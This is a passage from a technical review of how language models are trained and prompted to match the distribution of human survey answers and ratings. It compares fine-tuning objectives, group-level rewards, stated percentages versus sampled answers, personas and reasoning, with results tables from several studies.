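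The researchers also trained the model on opinion distributions. Each GlobalOpinionQA prompt gives a survey question and the share of people in one country who chose each answer, and the model must give one answer. On new questions, excess TV fell from 0.26 to 0.03. On book preferences by demographic group, a task absent from training, excess TV fell from 0.48 to 0.15. This training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points, more than chance would explain, while the IFEval score stayed within its normal range.

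These prompts contained the answer shares, so the results show how well the model samples, not how well it knows people. A harder version removed the shares, and excess TV still fell from 0.31 to 0.11. But that version mixed survey questions with draws from urns, and the prompt listed each urn's contents, so a model could work out the right shares for an urn by counting. The combined figure therefore doesn't show how well the model predicted a country's opinions.

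### Rewards for numeric ratings

The witness advantage treats a 3 and a 1 as equally wrong when the target is 4. For numbers, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the ranked probability score to any numeric value. If a model makes K predictions, x_1 to x_K, and the observed value is y, the group's score is

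$$R = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|x_k-y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}|x_k-x_l|$$

The first part rewards predictions for being close to the observed value. The second rewards them for being spread out, which, like the witness advantage, keeps them from collapsing onto one answer. Each prediction's reward is how much the group's score would fall without it.

Suppose the predictions are 3, 4 and 8 and the observed value is 5. Squared error would give the 8 the worst reward. CRPS gives the 8 and the 4 rewards of 0.36 each and the 3 only 0.11, because the 8 is the only prediction above the observed value, while the 4 is also below it and closer than the 3. On the ten-rater reply, a reward based on squared error would teach a model to answer 3.5 every time, a rating that nobody gave, whereas the best distribution under CRPS is the raters' own.

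Park and colleagues tested the method on predicting the speed and memory use of code and the properties of molecules, with 12 predictions per group. They applied the same correction to the width of every model's intervals, then checked how often a 90% interval contained the true value. The average gap from 90% was 3 percentage points for the CRPS reward, 15 for supervised fine-tuning and 42 for a squared-error reward. Each item had only one measured value, so the experiments didn't test whether the method recovers a real spread of opinion. With 12 predictions, the spread term is about a twelfth too small on average, which slightly favours distributions that are too narrow.

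## Training on survey answers: new questions, new populations and subgroups

A model that simulates a survey has to match the answers of a population, such as American women or Kenyan adults, whereas an LLM judge has to match the ratings that people give a particular reply. Researchers want predicted answers mainly before they run a survey, so the most useful test is on questions that were not in the model's training data.

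### What changes with a survey

The usual loss is still the KL divergence between the distribution of people's answers and the model's next-token probabilities for those answers. But the prompt now has to specify whose answers to predict, such as those of someone from Andorra. In that case, the target is the share of Andorran respondents who chose each answer, so each question has a separate target for each group.

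Survey samples also rarely mirror the population. Suppose a survey has 70 respondents over 50, of whom 30% support a policy, and 30 younger respondents, of whom 60% do. Overall support in the sample is 39%. If the two age groups are equally large in the population, the estimate should be 45%. Pollsters correct for this by giving each younger respondent more weight, but a model trained on the raw counts learns the 39% figure. Some of the studies below use raw counts, so their models learn to match the survey's respondents rather than the country's population.

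New questions, new groups and new surveys are harder tests than new respondents. If researchers hold out only some respondents, the training data already contain other people's answers to the same question, and those answers could serve as the prediction.

### New questions and new experiments

The largest test on US polls is in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as region, education or party. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four base models and tested them on OpinionQA, about 500 questions from other waves of the same panel, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the models'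 answers and each group's answers.

| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A resample of the human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The paper reports that fine-tuning cut the distance between the models' and people's answers on OpinionQA by 32% to 46% compared with the best baseline. Its main results give 32% to 40% across the four models, and the 46% figure seems to come from a comparison with a weaker prompt. The gain is large either way, and it carries over to a survey by another organisation. The best model's answers are still about three times as far from people's answers as those of a resample of the respondents. Adding more data would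 reduce the distance only slowly. A random quarter of the training set gave 72% to 78% of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to cut its distance from 0.096 to 0.07. Both test surveys cover only the United States.

Even a very small model can learn to match human survey answers more closely. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on OpinionQA without naming any group. On held-out questions, its average distance from the human answer distribution was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model and 0.17 with a single temperature fitted to the training questions. Choosing the best temperature for each question gave 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance. The held-out questions shared topics with the training questions, so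 this test was easier than a new survey would be. Jo found that transfer to other topics depended on how closely the topics were related. A model trained on questions from the game show Family Feud also lost some of its creative ability.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers from experiments rather than polls. In these experiments, researchers show people different texts and compare their answers. The dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. Each training example gives one person's demographic profile, the text they read, the question and their answer. Training uses these individual answers directly, so it needs no soft labels.

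On studies absent from training, fine-tuning reduced the Wasserstein distance between Qwen2.5 14B's answers and people's by 26%, and the fine-tuned model did 13% better than GPT-4o. The baseline was the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, so part of the 26% may come from undoing the narrowing of answers that post-training causes. When the training data included some of a study's experimental conditions, the improvement on its other conditions was 71%. This is an easier test because people in different conditions often answer the same questions, so the model has already seen roughly how those answers are spread. The measure scores each condition separately, but experimenters mostly care about the difference between conditions, which a model can get wrong even as its answers move closer to people's in each one.

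### Whether the model uses the group's name

A model can predict every group's answers better by learning how people in general answer. To test for this, Suh and colleagues gave the model one group's name and compared its predictions with another group's answers. People's answers differ more when their groups are further apart in education. The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, although it had trained on only two of them, while the original model did not. For age groups, which were absent from training, fine-tuning closed about 45% of the gap between prompting and the resampled respondents, compared with 47% for the groups in the training data.

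Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, measured how much the country name in the prompt contributes to a model's predictions. They fine-tuned seven models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on answers to 150 questions from the World Values Survey in 46 countries. The survey covers topics such as family, religion and politics. They tested the models on eight African countries, eleven countries with medium GDP, and questions on other topics. As a control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and real answers for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

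| Test set | Before training | Trained, random country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, questions from training | 0.350 | 0.174 | 0.119 |
| Medium-GDP countries, questions from training | 0.343 | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| Countries from training, new questions | 0.415 | 0.244 | 0.223 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.411 | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.416 | 0.236 | 0.216 |

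When the prompt names the wrong country, about three quarters of the gain remains for African countries on questions from the training data, and almost nine tenths remains for training countries on new questions. The model has therefore mostly learned how survey answers tend to be distributed, and has learned much less about how particular countries differ. Using a random wrong country slightly understates what the model learned about particular countries, because the random country sometimes resembles the right one.

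Cao and colleagues found the same weakness in the models' predictions, which varied less from country to country than people's answers do. This was true of all the models they examined, fine-tuned or not. The models had also learned to rely partly on the order of the options, and shuffling the options raised the divergence for African countries on training questions from 0.119 to 0.180. The training transferred to a different international survey by Pew, where the divergence for one set of countries fell from 0.383 to 0.233. Even so, the researchers advise against using such models to simulate surveys today.

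### Doing better than the sample

If a survey has already collected some answers to a question, that sample is a simple baseline for a fine-tuned model. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tested this baseline on five surveys by drawing a small sample of respondents for each question and trying to predict the distribution of answers in the full dataset. The sample's average Wasserstein distance from the full distribution was 0.135. Ordinary fine-tuning on the sample gave 0.121 for Qwen3 4B but 0.139 for Llama 3 8B, which is slightly worse than using the sample directly.

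Their own method adds a second stage of training, based on the idea that differences between groups are easier to learn than the groups' exact shares. Suppose that only a dozen respondents are rural women over 60. Their answers are too few to estimate a distribution, but the data contain many other pairs of groups that differ only in being rural or urban. The second stage has four steps:

1. Find all pairs of groups that differ in one trait, such as rural against urban.
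2. Rank each group's predicted answers from lowest to highest and compare the two groups at every tenth of the ranking. Pool these differences over all the pairs with the same change of trait.
3. Apply the pooled difference to the larger group's predicted distribution, which gives a target for the smaller group.
4. Train the model to match that target, updating only its prediction for the smaller group.

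This reduced the distance to 0.106 for Qwen and 0.113 for Llama. Put another way, a survey would need 53% to 69% fewer real respondents for the same accuracy. The method also helped on the test sets from Cao and colleagues. On new questions, Qwen's distance fell from 0.073 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.058, though when both the questions and the countries were new it only fell from 0.077 to 0.071. (Studies calculate this distance on different scales, so the figures are comparable only within one set of tests.)

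The method assumes that each trait has the same effect regardless of a person's other traits. If living in the countryside makes older people more conservative but has no effect on younger people, the pooled difference is wrong for both. Small groups are most exposed to this error because they have the least data of their own to correct it.

### Two studies of spread that seem to conflict

Two papers from September 2026 disagree about whether training on survey answers restores the spread of people's answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han's *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* concludes that it does, while Ziaei's *The Limits of Simulated Societies* finds that it narrows the answers further, most of all outside the West.

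| | Skobelev and colleagues | Ziaei |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Cross-entropy on single answers | DPO (two runs), GRPO (two), cross-entropy (one) |
| Models | Four, with 2 to 4 billion parameters | Qwen 3.5 9B and Tulu 3 70B |
| Test questions | The same as in training | Six new ones, after training on 15 |
| Prompt describes | A demographic group | One person, in about 60 words |
| Source of the distribution | Next-token probabilities | The top answer for each person |
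| Measure of spread | How often two answers match | Ratio of standard deviations |

Skobelev and colleagues measure spread by the chance that two independent answers are the same:

$$C(p) = \sum_k p_k^2$$

If people split 60/40 on a question, the chance that two randomly chosen answers match is 0.52. For a model that splits 95/5, the chance is 0.905, which is 1.74 times as high. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too concentrated. Across three surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before training, and the fourth was already close to 1. After training on more than about 3,000 answers, every model's median was within 10% of 1. Training on fewer answers could make the ratio worse. On the General Social Survey, the model that started close to 1 rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

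Like entropy, this measure doesn't depend on which answers are popular, but the median total variation distance, which does, also fell, from between 0.32 and 0.76 before training to between 0.06 and 0.11 with all the data. This fits the paper's theory. The gap between the model's and people's chances of a match can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence (in natural logarithms), so a model that gets close enough to people's shares must also get the spread right. The evidence about answers that are too spread out comes mainly from a separate experiment on computer programs, where two models started with too much variety and training brought both closer to the human level.

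Ziaei's most accurate model was Tulu 3 70B after DPO on the World Values Survey. Training raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% and cut its Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55. But the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64% to 50% of that of human answers. This ratio was 70% to 87% in the five Western countries and 11% in Nigeria.

Training can bring a model's answers closer to people's in Wasserstein distance while reducing their spread. Suppose half of a population answers 1 and half answers 3. A model that answers 3 and 5 equally often has the right spread, but its distance from the population is 2. If training makes it answer 2 every time, the distance falls to 1, but its answers no longer vary.

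The training objective explains much of the conflict. In Ziaei's DPO training, the preferred answer is the respondent's own and the rejected one is a different answer that someone else gave. DPO exaggerates any majority in such pairs. With the β of 0.05 used in training and a reference model that favoured neither answer, a 60/40 split would become more than 99.9% for the majority answer. The trained models behaved much like this. Sampling at temperature 1 instead of always taking the top answer changed only 3.7% of Tulu's answers. Cross-entropy training had a much smaller effect, lowering Qwen's ratio from 0.73 to 0.68. One GRPO run, which gave a higher reward the more people in the country had chosen the model's answer, lowered it to 0.21. Like the exact-match reward, this reward is highest when the model always gives the most common answer.

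The results also depend on how answers are read from the model. Ziaei mostly took the model's most probable answer for each simulated person, so answers could vary only between people with different descriptions. If 60% of the people who fit a description choose A, even a model with perfect probabilities gives A for all of them. Ziaei estimated that 31% of the spread would remain if a model gave the average answer for each description. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below their own estimates, which the paper treats as a sign that the model discards information in the descriptions. But these estimates assume average answers, and the most probable answers can vary less. If most people of every description answer 1, the most probable answer is always 1, and even a perfect model would show no spread.

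Ziaei partly blames cross-entropy, arguing that its optimum is the average answer for each description, but that is true of squared error. The optimum for cross-entropy is the full distribution. Ziaei sampled answers only from the two DPO models, so the cross-entropy model may have learned more of the distribution than its top answers showed.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Training with cross-entropy on enough answers gets the typical spread right for questions in the training data, and DPO on the same kind of data narrows that spread. Neither paper shows whether a model trained with cross-entropy keeps the right spread on new questions in countries such as Nigeria. Measuring next-token probabilities on held-out questions for each country would answer that.

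### What a low average distance can hide

Skobelev and colleagues report medians over thousands of question-group pairs, so the result can be good even if predictions for some groups are bad. Averages can also look good when a model misses differences between groups, because most groups answer most questions in similar ways. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are equally large. A model that ignores party and predicts 50% for everyone misses the whole 20-point gap, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence from each party is only about 0.005 (with natural logarithms), because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error.

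Ma and colleagues built this kind of predictor as a baseline for their study of OpinionQA. It draws every simulated respondent's answer from the overall distribution for the question, whatever the person's age, party or income. To test whether a model captures the differences between groups, they subtract the overall shares from each group's shares, for the model and for people, and correlate what is left:

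$$\mathrm{corr}\big(f_{q,g}(k) - f_{q,\text{all}}(k),\;\; p_{q,g}(k) - p_{q,\text{all}}(k)\big)$$

Here f is the model's share and p is people's share for answer k to question q in group g. A value of 1 means the model's groups differ in the same directions and relative proportions as real groups, though the differences may all be too small or too large. The table shows results for Qwen3 4B, averaged over three training runs for each trained model. "Known" questions were in the training data, though the respondents here are new, while "new" questions were not.

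| Method | Accuracy, known | Divergence, known | Group correlation, known | Accuracy, new | Divergence, new | Group correlation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores demographics | 46.4% | 0.0071 | −0.001 | 51.3% | 0.0062 | 0.012 |
| Untrained | 39.9% | 0.1688 | 0.218 | 51.5% | 0.1198 | 0.231 |
| KL training | 47.2% | 0.0075 | 0.077 | 45.9% | 0.0309 | 0.062 |
| Exact-match reward | 51.6% | 0.1036 | 0.301 | 53.5% | 0.1030 | 0.310 |
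| Exact-match and group reward | 52.4% | 0.0679 | 0.329 | 53.1% | 0.0879 | 0.328 |

On known questions, KL training does no better on divergence than the predictor that ignores demographics, and it tracks group differences less well than the untrained model. (On new questions, the baseline uses the real answers, so no method could use it in practice.)

KL training can still learn group differences. Suh and colleagues used the same loss, and their model learned how education groups differ. The way the two studies built their training examples may explain the different results. Suh and colleagues named one trait in each prompt and used the answers of people with that trait as the target. Ma and colleagues put up to 12 traits in the prompt, then picked one of the person's groups at random and used that group's answers as the target. For a Republican woman from the South, the target might be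 how Republicans answered, while for another woman with the same profile it might be how women or Southerners answered. The best prediction is then an average over all these groups, which dilutes the effect of party. With only eight sampled answers per test respondent, noise could easily hide the small differences that remain.

### Rewarding each group's shares

The group reward in the table's last row is the method that Ma and colleagues propose, Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards. It works as follows:

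1. For each question and group, compute the share of people who chose each answer. Skip groups with fewer than 50 answers.
2. Give the model one respondent's full profile and sample eight answers, each after some written reasoning. Count these answers towards every group to which the respondent belongs.
3. Update a running average of the model's shares for each of those groups, with a weight of 20% on the new answers. A batch has only 16 respondents spread over 174 questions, so it rarely contains two people with the same question.
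4. Pick one of the respondent's groups at random and reward each answer k by the gap between people's share and the model's running share:

$$R = p_{q,g}(k) - \bar f_{q,g}(k)$$

If 30% of Republicans favour a policy but the model has favoured it 45% of the time when answering as a Republican, the answer "favour" gets a score of −0.15. This score is similar to the witness advantage, but it compares shares within a demographic group instead of within one set of replies.

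For ordered answers, the reward for answer k is the sum of the gaps between people's and the model's cumulative shares from answer k upwards. Suppose people's shares for answers 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the model's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The cumulative gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0, so the rewards are 0.4, 0.3 and 0. Answer 1 gets the largest reward because the model's answers are too high overall, even though answer 2 has the larger shortfall.

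The total reward is the group reward plus 1 point if the answer matches the respondent's actual choice and 0.1 for correct formatting. Compared with training on the match and formatting alone, adding the group reward lowered the divergence by 34.5% on known questions and 14.6% on new ones. It also raised the group correlation in all three runs, while accuracy stayed about the same. The improvement in group differences was less consistent across topics. In the first run, the divergence was lower in 11 of 12 topic comparisons, but the group correlation was higher in only 7.

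The remaining divergence of 0.068 is nine times that of KL training. The reward for matching the respondent still favours common answers, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. On a question with two options, the respondent's real answer always has the higher total reward as long as the model's share for each option is within 50 percentage points of people's. The division removes the size of the difference between the two totals, so the group reward can have an effect only on questions with more options. The model's starting point may also contribute, because the researchers first fine-tuned it on its own written reasoning, keeping only examples that reached the respondent's real answer. That filter removes many respondents with unusual views, because the model rarely guesses their answers.

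The evidence comes from one dataset and one small model. The new questions come from another wave of the same panel, which may include some of the same respondents. The targets are raw counts, so they describe the panel's members and not the US population. The reward also measures the match for only one trait at a time, so a model could match the answers of women and of Republicans but still be wrong about Republican women.

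## Prompting and decoding: asking for a distribution against sampling one

Training a model on people's answers requires those answers and access to the model's weights. Researchers who have neither can still ask the model for one answer or for percentages, describe the person whose answer they want, add examples, let the model reason first, reword or reorder the options, or change the sampling temperature.

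Asking a model for percentages instead of single answers usually makes the largest difference. Suppose a researcher wants to know how Americans would answer a survey question. She can ask the model to play a hundred Americans, one per call, and count the answers, or she can ask it once what percentage of Americans would choose each option. With most current chatbots, asking for the percentages is much more accurate.

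### Why temperature can't rescue a collapsed answer

In the softmax formula, the odds between two options depend only on the gap between their scores, z, and the temperature, T:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{z_A - z_B}{T}$$

For a 70/30 split between answers A and B, the gap between their scores divided by the temperature has to be 0.85. Jang and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and found a gap of 14.75. The right split would need a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2, at which B would come up about once in 1,600 calls. Without the instruction the gap was only 6.5, so the instruction made the problem worse.

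A researcher who can read the scores can apply any temperature afterwards, but the right temperature varies from item to item. For a 50/30/20 target, GPT-4o's top two scores were 3.75 apart, which calls for a temperature of about 7. When the target was an even split between ratings 1 and 5, the top two scores were 9.21 apart, and no finite temperature would make their probabilities equal. Raising the temperature would also give larger shares to ratings 2, 3 and 4, which the prompt had ruled out.

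Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p, so it can only narrow a distribution. On a sample of 13 survey questions, neither temperature nor top-p brought the distribution of answers much closer to the real one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 cut the total variation distance (TV) between the two from 0.479 to 0.463, and the best top-p setting cut it by less than 0.01.

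Arabi and colleagues confirmed that the error arises before sampling. They calculated Qwen2.5-1.5B's exact answer probabilities for 27 targets with few possible outcomes, and the median TV was already 0.37. This explains why even choosing the best temperature for each target helped so little in their experiments.

### Three readings of the same models

In 2024, Meister and colleagues compared three ways of getting a distribution from a model. They asked models how groups such as Democrats, women or people from a particular country had answered survey questions, and how likely different groups were to read books from a New York Times list. The table gives the mean total variation distance (TV) between the models' distributions and people's real answers.

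| Model | Next-token probabilities | Thirty answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Giving every option an equal share scored 0.363, so the next-token probabilities of all three models were further from people's answers than a guess that uses no information, while their stated percentages were closer. Ignorance of public opinion can't fully explain this, because next-token probabilities were also far off for a biased coin, even when the prompt gave the probability of heads. The stated percentages and the lists of flips stayed close to that probability.

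The difference between the last two columns is harder to interpret, because some of the lists' extra error could come from their short length.

The percentages that models state are also good only by comparison. On the US survey and book questions, crowd workers who guessed how each group had answered had a mean TV of 0.250, and GPT-4 was closer, at 0.204. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other political party and nobody would base a social survey on such guesses.

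### Ten prompts for the same task

Jang and colleagues tried to get better single draws from GPT-4o by changing the prompt. They tested ten prompts on the same five targets as in their comparison of base and tuned models. Eight asked for one answer per call, and the other two asked for the whole distribution.

| What the prompt does | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| Asks for one draw | 0.52 |
| Reports how lopsided the model's earlier answers were | 0.47 |
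| Apologises for unclear instructions and repeats the target | 0.48 |
| Describes the problem as some other assistant's | 0.50 |
| Names the bias and asks the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Shows 20 example draws | 0.50 |
| Asks for silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Gives an algorithm for drawing at random | 0.48 |
| Asks for a list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| Asks for percentages, from which a program then draws | 0.03 |

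The algorithm failed because it needs a random number, which the model has to make up. For the 70/30 target, the model is supposed to pick a number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it is below 0.7. GPT-4o followed this procedure correctly, but its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time. On one of the uneven five-way targets, its answer matched the number it had written in only 20% of calls.

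The lists are accurate but not random. When GPT-4o wrote ten separate lists for the same target, the order of the items was almost identical each time, and its coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. The error was as large for one-item lists as for ordinary single answers, but it was 0.05 or less on all four targets tested when the lists had ten items. The model seems to arrange the list so that its proportions match the target, which it can't do with only one item.

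Newer models had the same problem. Jang and colleagues repeated the plain request and the list request with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Single answers missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests, while the lists never missed by more than 0.05. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average error on single answers, at 0.29.

In all these tests, a model could state the distribution by copying numbers from the prompt. The large difference in the table is therefore good evidence that single draws are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the models can estimate how people's answers are distributed when the prompt doesn't give the numbers.

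### A hundred personas or one question

Jang and colleagues' survey experiment is a better test of that. It used 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 Americans with the race, sex, age, education, income and party of real Pew respondents. This method, called persona aggregation or "silicon sampling", gave a mean TV distance of 0.46 from the real answers. A single call asking for the population's percentages, without personas, gave 0.22.

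The personas failed partly because each one's answers varied too little. For 57% of persona-question pairs, all 50 repeated runs produced the same answer. Six demographic traits don't determine a person's opinion, so real people who fit the same description would have varied more. Choosing personas that matched each question's actual respondents didn't help, and the total variation distance was 0.48.

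Personas were less accurate than the model's stated percentages even on the 25 questions where those percentages were furthest from public opinion, with an error of 0.49 compared with 0.34.

Verbalized sampling uses stated probabilities to produce varied text as well as survey estimates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a prompt that asks for, say, five jokes with a probability for each, after which a program picks one according to those probabilities. On the OpinionQA questions, verbalized sampling had a TV of 0.23, which was not significantly different from the result of plainly asking for percentages.

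Verbalized sampling may not need the probabilities to work. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a prompt that only asks for many answers in one reply. On simple questions with up to 100 answers requested, GPT-4o's coverage was 87% with verbalized sampling and 93% with the simpler prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 94% and 92%.

### Varying the prompt between calls

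Some simulations need an answer from each persona, for example because the personas will later discuss their answers. For these, Jang and colleagues propose Prompt-Perturbed Argyle (PPA), named after Lisa Argyle, whose team developed the persona method. Each call randomly picks one of four option orders, one of three question phrasings and one of three positions for the persona's description. The number of calls stays the same. The table gives the mean TV on the OpinionQA questions.

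| Model | 100 personas, fixed prompt | 100 personas, varied prompt | One request for percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

For GPT-4o, this cut the error by 21%. In a test on 13 of the questions, changing only the order of the options gave 60% of the gain, and changing only the phrasing gave 56%. Changing both gave nearly all of the gain, so the position of the persona's description hardly mattered. Random changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words gave only 13%.

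When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, almost any added variety reduces the error, even pure noise. For example, a model that always picked the first option would look much less certain if the order of the options kept changing, but its answers would still contain no information about people. The researchers checked whether the new variety followed real differences. On 25 questions, the correlation between the model's Democrat-Republican gap and the real one rose from 0.57 to 0.68. The pooled answers of two open models also moved closer to the percentages those models stated, and ended up closer to those percentages than to an even split across the options.

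This suggests that the added variety isn't all noise, but with 25 questions, the rise in correlation could be chance. It would also help to compare the results with a baseline that gives every answer an equal share. That baseline scored 0.363 in Meister and colleagues' benchmark, about the same as GPT-4o with varied prompts here, though the questions differ.

### When stated percentages are no better

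Stating a distribution doesn't work for every model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small model in Arabi and colleagues' experiments, could name the type of distribution and its parameters for 90% to 100% of the targets in five families. But the probabilities it wrote out had a median total variation distance (TV) of 0.71 and were as inaccurate as its draws. Many of these targets had more than a dozen possible outcomes, compared with at most five in Jang and colleagues' ten-prompt test, so the model had to get many more numbers right.

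In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of exception when they tested general chatbots and models fine-tuned to imitate people on economic games and a personality survey. The table compares the two methods by Wasserstein distance, on a scale of 0 to 100 for the games and 1 to 5 for the survey. The sampled columns pool each model's individual answers.

| Model | First move in a game: sampled | Stated | Survey answer, given demographics: sampled | Stated | Survey answer, given 49 other answers: sampled | Stated |
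|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.2 | 10.5 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.9 | 12.2 | 1.14 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Centaur 70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The frontier models of mid-2026 still matched people more closely when they stated a distribution than when their answers were sampled. In the games, Claude Opus 5's stated percentages were three times as close to people's moves as its sampled moves were. When it predicted survey answers from demographics, its stated percentages were twice as close. Across all nine tasks, its sampled answers had only 53% of the standard deviation of people's answers.

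The gap reversed in favour of sampling for most of the general chatbots in the table when the prompt contained a person's answers to the other 49 survey questions. This information differs from person to person, so even a model that always gives its most probable answer will produce a spread of answers. The comparison gives sampling an advantage, because the request for percentages contained no information about individuals. Still, the result suggests that personas fail partly because a few demographic traits give too little information about a person.

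Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, matched people more closely on all nine tasks when it was sampled than when it stated percentages. Its sampled answers had 93% of the human standard deviation. Huang and colleagues conclude that models trained on human behaviour tend to do better when sampled, but that conclusion depends heavily on Centaur. For the three other such models they tested both ways, stated percentages were closer to people's answers in 14 of 27 comparisons.

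### Size or training

Size seems to affect how well a model can state a distribution. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model couldn't do it reliably. In BehaviorBench, stating the distribution was better than sampling from it on five of the nine tasks for Qwen3 4B, and on seven or eight for Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Size matters less for sampling single answers. Arabi and colleagues found that larger untrained models were no better at sampling than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and much larger chatbots failed most of Jang and colleagues' tests.

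Training has a clearer effect on sampling. Centaur and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Llama does better when it states a distribution and Centaur does better when its answers are sampled. BehaviorBench also includes two models that Kolluri and colleagues trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on data from social science experiments. When these models predicted survey answers from demographics, the sampled answers had a distance of 0.55 for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 for the one trained with DPO. This fits DPO's tendency to exaggerate majorities.

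Ordinary post-training seems to leave the ability to describe a distribution intact. When Jang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for lists of 20 draws, the base version missed their five targets by 0.08 on average and the instruction-tuned version by 0.06. But the tuning made the model's single draws much less accurate.

The most plausible explanation is therefore that training causes most of the gap, but a model must be large enough for its stated percentages to be useful. These studies don't settle the question, because none of them varied size and training separately while keeping the prompts and targets the same.

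### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning before answering could help a model consider why people might disagree, or it could lead the model to settle on one answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. Its 60 set-ups combined three kinds of reasoning, five model sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters, prompts with and without examples, and stated or sampled answers.

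In more than 90% of the comparisons, asking a model for the share of annotators who chose each label gave a closer match to the actual shares than sampling its answers did. But sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label, so a team that tests its prompts only on majority labels could pick the method that matches the distribution less well.

To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared ordinary chat models answering directly, the same models prompted to reason step by step (chain-of-thought), and DeepSeek-R1-style models trained to reason at length through RLVR. The prompts contained no examples. The table gives the average distance between the share the model stated and the annotators' actual share, on items where at least a third of annotators were in the minority.

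| Task | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | RLVR-style reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between replies | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Chain-of-thought was best on every task. The RLVR-style models did better than direct answers on four of the five tasks, but with examples in the prompt, they had the largest error on four of the five. RLVR-style models came closer to the annotators than the chat models in only 18% of all the controlled comparisons on these contested items. Forcing the RLVR-style models to think for longer rarely made a significant difference.

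The researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and the corresponding chat model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took account of people's different backgrounds.

However, a model can score well on the contested items just by hedging. Annotators split between 50/50 and 67/33 on all of them, so always answering 50% would give an error of at most 0.167, lower than every figure in the table. On randomly chosen items, many of which people agree on, the RLVR-style models were closer to the annotators in 62% of comparisons. Their main weakness may therefore be overconfidence on divisive items, which adds little error on a dataset where most items are clear.

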